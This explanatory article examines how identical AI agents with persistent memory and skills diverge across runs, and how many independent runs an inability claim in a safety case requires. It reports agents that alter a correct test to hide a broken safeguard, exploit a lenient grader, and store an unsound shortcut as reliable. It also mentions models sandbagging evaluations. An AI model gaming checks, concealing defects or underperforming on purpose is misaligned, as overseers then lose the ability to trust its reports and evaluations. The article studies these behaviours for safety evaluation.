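# How far identical AI agents diverge as they accumulate memory and skills, and how many runs an inability claim needs

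## Agents that keep memory and skills, and claims about what they cannot do

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task. The model reads the situation, chooses an action such as clicking a button or running a command, reads the result and repeats until it stops. Most agents start every task in the same state. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, explains that an agent usually takes a task, returns an answer and then resets, losing whatever it learned along the way.

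Resetting an agent between tasks wastes effort, but it keeps safety reasoning simple. Nothing from one task can carry over to the next, so a designer who has checked the prompt and tool permissions for a single task has checked most of what matters. Some agents keep memory anyway because it is useful. A coding assistant may keep notes on a repository's conventions for weeks, and a support agent may carry a customer's case across many conversations. Ding and colleagues conclude that the single-episode argument no longer holds for such agents, because what the agent does today depends on what it stored earlier.

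An agent can change without being retrained. A language model's output depends on its weights (the numbers that training sets) and on the text in front of it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that the weights typically stay fixed after deployment. The material around the model changes: notes on past tasks, prompts, and skills, which are reusable procedures that the agent keeps as written steps or code. All such material that an agent carries from one task to the next is its *stored state*.

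### How the stored state changes

The agent works in a loop. When a task arrives, the agent searches its stored state for anything relevant and adds what it finds to the model's context, the text the model reads before it acts. It then acts step by step and receives a result, such as an error message or a verdict on whether the task succeeded. The agent writes a new memory or skill based on the record of its actions and their results, so the next task begins with a different stored state.

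Chen and colleagues formalize this by writing the agent at step $t$ as $\mathcal{A}_t$, which has four parts: the model's parameters ($\Theta_t$), its memory and context ($\mathcal{M}_t$), its tools and skills ($\mathcal{T}_t$), and the workflow rules together with the routing of work between agents ($\mathcal{W}_t$). When $\Theta_t$ is held constant, the other three make up the stored state. Their loop also splits the writing step between a mechanism that proposes candidate updates and a selection rule that picks one of them, or none, to carry into $\mathcal{A}_{t+1}$. Both the agent's actions and the selection are random draws in this model, so two agents with an identical $\mathcal{A}_t$ can have a different $\mathcal{A}_{t+1}$. An early chance difference can persist because later tasks build on it.

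A *task stream* is an ordered list of the tasks an agent meets. An *accumulation run*, or run, is one pass through a task stream from a stated initial memory. To test what an agent can do partway through a run, an evaluator can copy its stored state and freeze the copy as a *snapshot*. The evaluator can repeat the same test from the snapshot many times without changing it, whereas a live agent would learn from the test.

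### Two designs for memory

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, re-tested two designs they treat as representative of the field, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. The designs differ in what the agent writes down and how much of it the model sees later.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a web agent that stores workflows, which are routines that recur across tasks. Each workflow has a short description of its goal and a series of steps, and each step gives the state of the page, the reasoning and the action as an executable command. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. The agent extracts workflows only from its records of successful attempts and replaces specific details with placeholders, so that an errand to buy dry cat food becomes a routine for finding any product. It keeps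 a separate memory for each website and adds every workflow in that memory to the model's context for every later task on the site.

Workflows can build on one another. On a map site, the agent stored a routine for finding a place by its name. When a later task required a place's zip code, the agent reused the routine's opening steps, added new ones and stored the result as a new workflow. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web-browsing tasks, the design reached a success rate of 35.5% with GPT-4, 12 percentage points (pp) higher than the 23.5% of the best earlier autonomous agent.

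In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the agent stores lessons instead of routines. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a body that holds the reasoning. Here too, a language model labels each attempt a success or a failure without access to the right answer. The lessons record strategies from successes and pitfalls to avoid from failures. The agent simply adds new lessons to the memory, which starts empty.

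The bigger difference is in retrieval, where ReasoningBank compares the new task with past ones using embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and adds only the lessons from the closest matches to the model's instructions. A lesson can therefore go unused for many tasks and then affect the next one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank raised the success rate on 684 WebArena tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%.

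Those gains were measured on older models. Ye and colleagues' GPT-5-mini agent passed 54.8% of the WebArena tasks without memory. It passed 56.3% with ReasoningBank and 54.1% with Agent Workflow Memory, each averaged over three runs, and the ReasoningBank gain was too small to distinguish from chance. So stored state can make an agent more capable, but accumulating more of it does not reliably improve the agent.

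### Three tasks with one set of weights

A hypothetical agent does clerical work for an online shop. It starts with an empty memory, saves lessons as ReasoningBank does, and also saves scripts.

The first task is to find out how much the shop refunded in March. The agent searches its stored state and finds nothing. It enters 1 March with the day first, the report page treats the date as 3 January, and the total comes out wrong. The attempt is judged a failure, and the agent writes a lesson that this page takes the month first and that the report's heading shows which period it covers.

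The next request is for the five products that customers returned most often in March. The wording resembles the earlier task, so the search retrieves the lesson on dates, and the agent gets the period right. The page sorts only the rows on screen, so the agent exports the whole table and writes a ten-line script that counts returns per product. This time the verdict is success, and the agent saves the script with a note on when to use it.

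The last task is harder. The agent must find every customer who returned more than a third of their orders this year. It retrieves the lesson and the script, exports two tables, changes a couple of lines in the script and finishes in a dozen steps. With an empty memory, it would have had to discover the date format, the sorting problem and the export in one attempt, and could easily have run out of steps first.

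The agent's weights have not changed since the start. Yet an evaluator who used the last task as a test might see the agent fail with an empty memory and succeed with a snapshot of the stored state taken after the second task. Luck also played a part, because the agent would never have written the lesson about dates if it had happened to type the first date in the right order.

This hardly matters for refunds, but it matters a good deal when the test is for something dangerous and the system is released because it failed.

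### Inability claims and safety cases

An *inability claim* is a claim, made to justify deploying a system, that the system cannot do a specified dangerous thing. It usually appears in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes the safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of a system's development until its retirement.

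In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe what such a document could look like for advanced AI. It would show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated deployment window is below an acceptable threshold (their example is 0.1%). They sort the possible arguments into four groups. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A control argument relies on safeguards, a trustworthiness argument on the system behaving well despite being able to cause a catastrophe, and a deference argument on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

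Nobody can safely test whether a system would help to build a weapon, so an inability argument relies on proxy tasks. A red team (people who take the attacker's side) lists ways someone could use the system to do grave harm. It then designs harmless tasks that any system able to carry out those plans could also do. The developers fine-tune the system on demonstrations of the tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and show that it still fails. They must also argue that fine-tuning does bring out hidden ability and that the red team is good enough at thinking like an attacker. Inability is harder to prove than ability, because a developer can prove that a capability exists by demonstrating it, while a failed test may only mean that the tester did not find the right prompt.

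A further premise is that the systems must remain incapable of the proxy tasks "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window". Clymer and colleagues give examples that involve changes to the weights, such as a model that trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. But an agent that writes notes and saves scripts also learns during deployment, so the premise covers it too. They suggest monitoring after deployment, forecasts of capability, and a margin of safety between what the system can do and what would be dangerous. For an agent with memory, the margin has to be wider than any gain in capability from accumulated memory and skills, and someone has to measure that gain.

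*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a safety case for cyberattacks. Its top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this claim into risk models, each of which names an attacker, a type of harm and a target. In one example, a technically minded non-expert uses the system to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Each risk model leads to proxy tasks, here security exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text. Each proxy task has a performance threshold, and the supporting evidence is evaluation results that fall below it. The template also records *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. For example, commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to choose tasks on which the system does badly.

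Much of the template guards against under-elicitation, which means that a test brings out less than the system can do. Goemans and colleagues name two sources of it: evaluators who do not try hard enough, and systems that underperform on purpose. They assume, without evidence, that these are all the key sources. Testing an agent with an empty memory seems to be another. It could count as insufficient effort, since the template already has evaluators equip the model with tools and supporting software where the risk model requires them. But evaluators would still have to run the agent through three hundred tasks to learn what it can do after them, because work on prompts and tools would not reveal this.

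The difference is easy to write down. Let $Q(S)$ be the agent's true score on the proxy tasks with stored state $S$, and let $c$ be the threshold. A test with the initial memory $S_0$ supports the claim that $Q(S_0) < c$. A deployment over $T$ tasks needs

$$Q(S_t) < c \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T,$$

and chance affects every $S_t$ after the first. When a run's stored state lifts the agent to $c$ or above, that is a *threshold crossing*. Goemans and colleagues treat their claims as simply true or false. They suggest that later work attach probabilities to them, and they leave open how many evaluation setups are enough.

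Developers still make judgements of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability: CB-1, which concerns the synthesis of known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capability but not CB-2. It rules out CB-2 because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had led to the same judgement for that model. In Anthropic's view, those weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 could stand in for scarce human experts. Only the CB-2 judgement is an inability claim. Anthropic can no longer make such a claim for CB-1, and it deploys the model with expanded biological safeguards, which amounts to a control argument in Clymer and colleagues' terms. They had expected this progression,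 since they rated inability arguments strong in principle but weak at scaling to more capable systems.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict but asked what higher score would have crossed the threshold. Without a stated score, nobody can tell whether a run has crossed it.

To make such a claim about an agent that keeps its memory, a developer would have to let the stored state build up from task to task during testing. A single run would be weak evidence because it follows only one of the many histories the agent could have had. The developer would need *independent runs*, which share the same setup but no memory, messages or random draws. The run-to-run standard deviation, $\tau$, measures how much the true quality of the stored state differs between these runs. Evaluators have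 to separate it from the test noise, $\sigma$, which is how much the score of one fixed snapshot varies when they repeat the same test. How many independent runs, all without a threshold crossing, does a developer need before claiming that the agent lacks a dangerous capability?

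## How chance differences grow into different memories

Two identical agents given the same list of tasks can end up with different stored states only if chance first creates a small difference and something in the agent's loop then preserves or enlarges it.

### Where chance enters

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Ye and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini at its default temperature of 1.0, which leaves the probabilities as the model computed them. A web task takes many steps, each with many tokens, so two attempts at the same task soon diverge.

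In their runs without memory, the agent attempted all 812 WebArena tasks three times, starting from the same empty state each time. It passed 65.4% of the tasks at least once but only 43.3% all three times, so on roughly 180 tasks, whether it passed depended on chance. In a run with memory, each of those tasks could add either a strategy that worked or a warning about one that didn't.

At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. A hosted model can still give different answers to the same prompt. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two tokens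 are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text then builds on a different token. An evaluator who rents a model through a web service cannot control the batches.

The environment adds randomness when websites time out or pages load with parts missing. The verdict on an attempt can also vary. Ye and colleagues found the language-model judge used in the original designs so noisy that they gave the agent the benchmark's own verdict instead.

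A memory note is itself a model output, so it too can vary by chance. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models a tool for keeping notes. In one experiment, users complained that uncritical feedback had let errors through. Three of the models wrote a note every time, while Opus 4.7 wrote one in 70% of its sessions. An agent that writes no note has nothing to carry forward from that session. The complaint came in ten versions, which may explain part of the variation.

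The last source of chance differences is which tasks an agent receives, and in what order. An evaluator can give every run the same task stream, but a deployed agent's tasks and their order depend on its users.

### How one lucky answer spreads

Most of these accidents would average out if each task were independent, but memory lets an accident on one task affect later ones. Suppose an agent happens to solve a task in an unusual way and writes a lesson about the method. When the agent retrieves that lesson for a similar task, it is more likely to use the method again. If the method works again, the agent writes a second lesson about it, so the next search can find two.

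Ye and colleagues found a case of this while reading the memories that ReasoningBank agents had written on WebArena's map site. Many tasks there involve finding the distance or travel time between two places, and are meant to be solved using the site's route planner. One task was to determine whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The directions page showed no route, only messages that JavaScript was unavailable.

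The agent worked around the problem by taking the coordinates of both places from the page's address and applying the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. It multiplied the result, 21.7 km, by 1.3 because roads are not straight, and assumed a range of driving speeds. It answered yes, with an estimate of 20 to 40 minutes. The grader checked only that the answer contained the word "yes", so the attempt passed.

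The agent then stored a lesson that recommended the method as "a reliable fallback when live routing is unavailable". On later travel-time tasks, agents retrieved such lessons and used the formula again. Chance appeared to determine whether and when the formula first entered a run's memory. The earlier it entered, the more often the agent retrieved and used it.

Ye and colleagues say only that this "may contribute" to the variance across runs. Their caution is fair, because they inspected a sample of the memories by hand and did not rerun the agent with the Haversine lessons removed. Their explanation is consistent with the scores on map tasks, where the standard deviation across three runs was 3.9 pp with ReasoningBank and 1.3 pp without memory. Deleting the lessons from one copy of a run and leaving them in another would be a much better test.

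### Agents repeat what they have stored

The feedback works only if agents follow their memories, a tendency called *experience-following*. Liang and colleagues tested this in a setting where following the memory was wrong. Their agents first did legitimate maintenance on code that was correct and locked against editing but had an outdated test, so the right repair was to update the test. Each agent kept a note on how to do such repairs. The agents then faced 50 new cases in which the test was correct but the locked code had a broken safeguard. They should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem.

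With notes from ten repair sessions, Sonnet 5 altered the test in 82% of attempts so that it no longer caught the defect, compared with 3% without memory. With notes from a single session, it did so in 54% of attempts. Across the five models, 79% of the altered tests kept the same check and changed the expected answer to the faulty output, the same repair that had been correct before.

The form of the memory made a large difference. When Sonnet 5 received raw transcripts of the same sessions instead of its own notes, it hid the defect in under 1% of attempts. Sonnet 4.6 hid it in 45% of attempts with transcripts, up from 11% without memory, so raw transcripts are not always harmless. Liang and colleagues loaded every memory automatically, so their experiment measures only how a loaded memory affects behaviour and does not test retrieval. The effect looks strong. If one session can change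 behaviour on half of a later set of tasks, a single accident in what an agent writes down can matter a great deal.

An error can also remain after the lesson that introduced it is gone. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. A faulty lesson influences how the agent carries out a task, and the agent stores a record of that attempt. When the agent later draws new lessons from its stored records, the same error can reappear in one of them, even if the old lesson was not part of the input. Deleting the original lesson leaves the records and the newer lessons in place.

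They split one round of this process into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability that the records chosen for writing a new lesson include one the agent produced with a faulty lesson in its context. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the new lesson is then faulty as well, and $\eta$ the probability that the agent stores it. The probability that a round adds a faulty lesson by this path is

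$$q \times \alpha \times \eta.$$

With made-up values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the result is 0.18, or about one round in six. The formula doesn't show that the number of errors grows, because maintenance could lower any of the three values. Wang and colleagues' evidence of reproduction is also only an association. They label a lesson faulty based on how later tasks turned out, which cannot establish that the lesson caused the failures.

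### The Pólya urn, a minimal model

A simple probability model, the *Pólya urn*, shows why this kind of feedback leaves runs permanently different. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, you draw a ball at random, then put it back with another ball of the same colour. In the map example, red could stand for lessons that recommend the Haversine formula and blue for lessons that recommend the route planner.

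The first draw is a coin toss. If it comes up red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. If it comes up blue, that chance is 1/3. Here are two possible runs:

| Draw | Run A draws | Red share in A | Run B draws | Red share in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1/2 (50%) | – | 1/2 (50%) |
| 1 | red | 2/3 (67%) | blue | 1/3 (33%) |
| 2 | red | 3/4 (75%) | red | 2/4 (50%) |
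| 3 | blue | 3/5 (60%) | blue | 2/5 (40%) |
| 4 | red | 4/6 (67%) | blue | 2/6 (33%) |
| 5 | red | 5/7 (71%) | blue | 2/7 (29%) |

Each new ball moves the share less than the one before, because the urn is fuller. After 100 draws, a single ball changes the share by less than 1 percentage point. The share therefore settles in every run, but different runs can settle at different values. With this starting urn, the final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, and its standard deviation across runs is about 29 percentage points. Someone who watched only one run could easily mistake its stable share for a property of the urn.

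The model also reproduces the effect of timing. Drawing a red ball on the first draw raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 67%, but drawing one when the urn already holds 51 of each colour raises it only to 50.5%.

Real agents differ from the urn in ways that mostly weaken the effect. The urn reinforces both colours equally, but a poor method fails more often than a good one, and a ReasoningBank agent writes warnings after failures. Agents also retrieve memories by similarity, so a lesson about driving times will rarely affect a shopping task.

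Now suppose the urn loses old balls as it gains new ones. It always keeps the two original balls and holds ten added ones. Each draw adds a ball of the drawn colour and removes one of the ten older added balls at random. If one run starts with ten added red balls and another with ten added blue ones, their red shares start at 92% and 8%. The gap between the expected shares halves about every 41 draws and is below 3 pp after 200. In the original urn, the expected gap between runs that started with these shares would stay at 83 pp.

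So forgetting brings runs back together, but only on average over time. At any moment in a long run, the number of red balls among the ten is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten, so snapshots from two runs can still look very different even though neither run is stuck. The two permanent balls, which represent what the shared model would do with no memory, are essential here too. Without them, the forgetful urn would eventually fill up with one colour and stay that way.

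### Noisy selection

Runs can also drift apart when an agent tests its changes before keeping them. In many self-improving agents, a model proposes an edit to the prompt or a skill, the agent tries some tasks with the edited version, and the edit stays if the score goes up. This protects against bad memories only if the score distinguishes good edits from bad ones.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, found that a single attempt usually isn't enough to tell which of two skills is better. They collected 100 candidate skills and tried each one at least eight times on each of 11 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs that an agent does by typing commands. A selection rule used one attempt per skill, and the researchers used the remaining attempts to estimate which skills were better. Given two skills, the rule picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better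 than tossing a coin. Language models that read the full record of the attempt did no better, at 45% to 49%.

Some candidates were better than others. In a separate pool of 100 skills, the best skill for each task had an estimated average success rate of 61.8%, compared with 49.2% for a skill picked at random. Most of that difference was luck, since picking the best of 100 identical skills would have given 58.4% by the same method. The remaining 3.4 percentage points or so are real improvement, which is very hard to detect in one or two attempts.

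A rough calculation shows how hard it is to tell whether an edit helped. When Zeng and colleagues repeatedly tested a fixed version of an agent on a Terminal-Bench test set of 53 tasks, its scores typically had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The agents they studied choose their edits using only 18 tasks, where the same noise would be about 7 points. If an edit makes the agent 2 points better, the difference between the new and old scores would have a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the better version would score higher only 58% of the time.

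The same noise can make an agent appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose an agent scores its starting version and three edited versions that perform no differently, then keeps the one with the highest score. If the noise follows a bell curve, that score will be about 7 percentage points above the true score on average.

Zeng and colleagues examined two methods, SkillOpt-Lite, which edits a skill document, and GEPA, which rewrites a prompt. According to their appendix, they used eight runs for each pairing of a method with one of two models, although the main text could be read as eight runs per method. They re-tested every intermediate version on the same 18 tasks, aiming for eight attempts per task where the original runs had used one. The runs' own scores showed improvements of 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points, but the re-tests showed changes between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

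Meanwhile the runs had moved apart. They all started from the same version, so the variance in true quality between them was initially zero. By the final round, after subtracting the noise of the re-tests, it had reached 4.2 to 24.5 squared pp, depending on the method and model, which is a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 5 pp. Zeng and colleagues describe each round as a step in an unguided random walk. If every accepted edit moved true quality up or down by 2 pp at random, the variance across runs would be 4 squared pp after one edit, 12 after three and 24 after six. Average quality would stay the same, while some runs would become noticeably more capable and others less.

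A lucky score can also end a run's progress early. In a further experiment with SkillOpt-Lite, an ordinary candidate sometimes scored very high by chance and became the version that later candidates had to beat. They could not match the inflated score, so the run stalled within four rounds, and chance again determined which version it was stuck with.

### What pulls runs together

The strongest common influence is the model itself, because identical weights produce the same inclinations in every run, including the same mistakes. Ye and colleagues' agents could only operate a browser, but across many different sites they kept writing lessons that recommended using the site's API (an interface for programs).

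Runs also tend to agree when an improvement is large enough to stand out from the noise. Zeng and colleagues found an example in SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet edits. Its released grader treated cells with formulas as empty, so an agent could gain about 30 percentage points by writing plain values instead. All eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, discovered this. Under a corrected grader, writing plain values gained only about 6 points, or two or three of the 39 tasks used for selection, and only 2 of 12 new runs ended with an agent that did it. By the same logic, a dangerous skill that greatly helps with everyday tasks would probably appear in almost any run, while one that helps only slightly might appear in a few.

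Checking memories before storing them should also help, but how much depends on what the agent checks. The Haversine lesson came from an attempt that the benchmark's grader had passed, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the method was sound. More careful checks also may not make runs more alike. When Zeng and colleagues had SkillOpt-Lite average 16 attempts per task before accepting an edit, the mean final score over 16 runs rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, while the best run rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. The gap between the average run and the best one therefore grew from 3.4 to 8.3 percentage points. This is a problem for an inability claim, which is refuted if even the best run alone crosses the threshold.

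Merging duplicates weakens the feedback more directly, because a tenth lesson about the Haversine formula no longer adds a tenth entry to memory. Agent Workflow Memory compares each new workflow with those it already holds, while ReasoningBank adds new lessons without such a check. In Ye and colleagues' main results, the spread between runs was larger with memory than without it in 7 of 12 task categories for Agent Workflow Memory and in 10 of 12 for ReasoningBank. This difference is in the expected direction, but the two designs differ in several other ways, and each spread comes from only three runs.

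There is similar evidence for forgetting. Wang and colleagues built an agent that keeps the records of its attempts but writes fresh guidance for each task, then discards it. They compared it with a version that stored the guidance, using two models and two benchmarks. Discarding the guidance gave higher success rates in all four model-benchmark pairs and, in three of the four, a smaller spread across three runs. The largest difference was with Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Success there was 54.7% (standard deviation 2.9 pp) when the agent discarded its guidance and 26.7% (standard deviation 6.1 pp) when it kept it. The stored records can still influence later tasks, so this is only partial forgetting.

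Agents with different memories can still have similar abilities. Zeng and colleagues also ran ReasoningBank on SpreadsheetBench with six models, at least eight times each. The agent wrote a separate memory in each run, but the standard deviation in true quality between runs was at most 0.6 percentage points for every model.

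## Why one long run is a sample of one

Zeng and colleagues had at least eight runs to compare, so they could tell that their ReasoningBank agents were about equally good at spreadsheet tasks. A developer with a single run has nothing to compare it with, no matter how long it is or how carefully evaluators test the memory it produced.

If the developer freezes one snapshot of the agent and deploys it with no further writing to memory, the inability claim covers only that stored state, and testing it is enough. But an agent that builds up its own memory in deployment will have a different history from the agent in the test, so the claim has to cover every history that the setup (the model, the memory design and the task stream) could produce.

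### Two sources of variance

If an evaluator tests the final snapshot of a run once, the score could have come out differently for two reasons. The run might have produced a different stored state, or the same stored state might have scored differently on a repeat of the test.

The observed score is $Y = Q(S) + \epsilon$, where $Q(S)$ is again the true score with stored state $S$ (the average over endless repeats of the test) and $\epsilon$ is noise that averages zero for any given snapshot. The run-to-run variance and the variance of the test noise add up:

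$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \tau^2 + \sigma^2.$$

Some snapshots may give noisier scores than others, so $\sigma^2$ is an average over snapshots. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from the law of total variance, which splits any variance into the variance between groups plus the average variance within them. The split is exact and doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve.

Test noise can be substantial even when the stored state is frozen. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares repeated attempts by coding agents that start from identical instructions. With one model at a temperature of 1.0, the median pair of attempts first differed at the fifth token. At temperature zero, the median pair first differed at the 56th. In one pair, a slight difference in reasoning at the 94th token led to one attempt succeeding and the other failing.

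Averaging reduces both kinds of variance, but at different rates. If an evaluator does $R$ independent runs and tests each final snapshot $M$ times, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2}{RM}.$$

The number of tests per run, $M$, appears only in the second term. With one run, an evaluator can shrink that term by adding tests, as far as the budget allows, but the full $\tau^2$ remains.

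One of Zeng and colleagues' results makes a good example because its $\tau$ is large. They used GEPA, the method that rewrites a prompt, with GPT-5.4 nano on ALFWorld's household tasks. The average score over 16 runs was 60.6%, with an estimated $\tau$ of 7.4 pp and $\sigma$ of 2.9 pp. Putting those values into the formula gives:

| Runs | Tests per run | Total tests | Standard deviation of the average |
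|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.9 pp |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 7.4 pp |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.4 pp |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 3.8 pp |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 2.0 pp |
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 1.9 pp |

Sixteen tests of one run leave almost all of the uncertainty in place. Sixteen runs with one test each remove about three quarters of it. (The runs themselves cost money too, so equal numbers of tests don't mean equal budgets.)

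One run with many tests can also look far more precise than it is. An evaluator who treats the 16 tests as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.7 pp (2.9 divided by the square root of 16) and report a 95% interval of about ±1.4 pp. An interval for the setup's true average should be about ±15 pp. If true scores follow a bell curve, the narrow interval would contain that average only about 15% of the time.

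### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people in one village. The answers resemble one another, so a hundred interviews there are worth fewer than a hundred spread across the country. The *effective sample size* is the number of fully independent observations that would give an equally precise average. Here a fully independent observation is a new run tested once, and

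$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{RM}{1 + (M-1)\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The quantity $\rho$ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between runs. In the GEPA example it is 0.87, so 16 tests of one run are equivalent to 1.14 independent observations. More tests of the same run could not raise that number above 1.15.

A single run isn't always a poor basis for an average, because runs sometimes hardly differ. For ReasoningBank with the same model on SpreadsheetBench, Zeng and colleagues estimated a $\tau$ of 0.6 pp and a $\sigma$ of 1.7 pp. With those values, 16 tests of one run are worth about six independent observations, and no number of tests would be worth more than about nine. But nobody can tell from the run itself whether it resembles the GEPA case or the ReasoningBank case.

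### Estimating the two parts

To estimate the test noise, Zeng and colleagues look at how much the scores of each snapshot vary around that snapshot's own average. If $Y_{rj}$ is the score of run $r$ on test $j$, and $\bar{Y}_r$ is the average score of run $r$, then

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \left[\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(Y_{rj} - \bar{Y}_r\right)^2\right].$$

The spread between the run averages is a natural starting point for $\tau^2$, but it is too large, because each average still contains some test noise. Its expected value is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/M$. The estimator therefore subtracts the leftover noise, with $\bar{Y}$ as the average over all runs:

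$$\hat{\tau}^2 = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(\bar{Y}_r - \bar{Y}\right)^2 - \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2}{M}.$$

Here is a made-up example with three runs and four tests each:

| Run | Scores (%) | Average | Variance within the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58, 62, 60, 60 | 60 | 2.67 |
| B | 49, 51, 53, 51 | 51 | 2.67 |
| C | 55, 57, 53, 55 | 55 | 2.67 |

The estimate of $\sigma^2$ is 2.67, so $\hat{\sigma}$ is 1.6 pp. The three averages have a variance of 20.33. Subtracting 2.67/4 leaves 19.67, so $\hat{\tau}$ is 4.4 pp.

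Suppose the three averages had instead been 55, 55.5 and 56, with the same noise within each run. Their variance would be 0.25, and subtracting 0.67 would give −0.42. An estimated variance can be negative, though a true variance can't, when the run averages by chance lie closer together than test noise alone would usually put them.

Zeng and colleagues got a negative estimate for 9 of their 117 combinations of method, model and benchmark. They reported $\tau$ as zero in those cases, meaning it was too small to detect there. Most of the nine are on Terminal-Bench, where the test noise was largest and each combination had only eight runs with eight tests each. With that design and a $\sigma$ of 4 pp, a true $\tau$ of 1 pp would produce a negative estimate about three times in ten. Zeng and colleagues kept the negative values when they tracked how the variance changed over the course of a run,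 because replacing them with zeros would have biased the small early estimates upwards.

With one run, the estimator for $\tau^2$ is undefined. The only run average is also the overall average, so the sum is zero, and $R - 1$ is zero too. No other formula can fix this, because a score of 60% from one run is equally consistent with a setup in which every run ends near 60% and one in which runs end anywhere between 40% and 80%.

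Testing one run at several points still gives a sample of one. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), researchers copied an agent's stored memories or skills at six checkpoints, once before any learning and once after each of five opportunities to update, and tested the copies on tasks that the agent had not learned from. Each stored state grows out of the one before, so comparing the checkpoints is a good way to see how far one agent moved, but it doesn't show how far apart separate agents end up, which is what $\tau$ describes.

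### How badly a few runs measure spread

Two runs are enough to compute $\hat{\tau}$, but the result is close to worthless. If run averages follow a bell curve, a standard formula gives a 95% interval for their variance, and taking square roots gives one for the standard deviation, as HELM's *Interval Estimation for the Variance* (2008), a university mathematics text, explains. For an observed standard deviation $s$ from $R$ runs, the interval is

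$$s\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad \text{to} \quad s\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}},$$

where the two $\chi^2$ values are cut-off points of the chi-squared distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom. Dividing the limits by $s$ gives multipliers that depend only on the number of runs:

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 × estimate | 32 × estimate |
| 3 | 0.52 × estimate | 6.3 × estimate |
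| 8 | 0.66 × estimate | 2.0 × estimate |
| 16 | 0.74 × estimate | 1.5 × estimate |
| 30 | 0.80 × estimate | 1.3 × estimate |

Three runs with a standard deviation of 2 pp are therefore compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 1 pp to more than 12 pp. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because, as the statistics software maker GraphPad explains, a standard deviation can't fall below zero. This is a problem for a safety claim, where the developer most needs to rule out a large spread. The interval also describes the spread of run averages, which still contain some test noise, and subtracting that noise adds uncertainty to $\hat{\tau}$.

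When Ye and colleagues added three more ReasoningBank runs to their original three, the gap between the best and worst run on WebArena's shopping tasks grew from 3.2 to 8.0 percentage points. That gap can't shrink as runs are added. The standard deviation can, but it nearly doubled, from 1.3 to 2.5 points. On the GitLab tasks, the standard deviation fell from 3.3 to 2.8 points.

The three-run standard deviations that Ye and colleagues report are also a little low. On the map tasks, the best and worst ReasoningBank runs were 8.26 pp apart. With the usual formula, which divides by $R-1$, three runs with that gap have a standard deviation of at least 4.1 pp, but they report 3.9 pp. They seem to have divided by three instead of two, which makes a three-run standard deviation 18% too small. This affects runs with and without memory equally, so their comparison between the two still holds.

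Assuming a bell curve is itself optimistic. When Zeng and colleagues plotted the scores that single runs would report, many of the distributions had several separate peaks. Threshold crossings could easily be distributed this way. If only one run in twenty ever learns a certain trick, about two in three samples of eight runs will include none that learned it, and the spread estimated from those samples will be close to zero.

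### One success proves more than one failure

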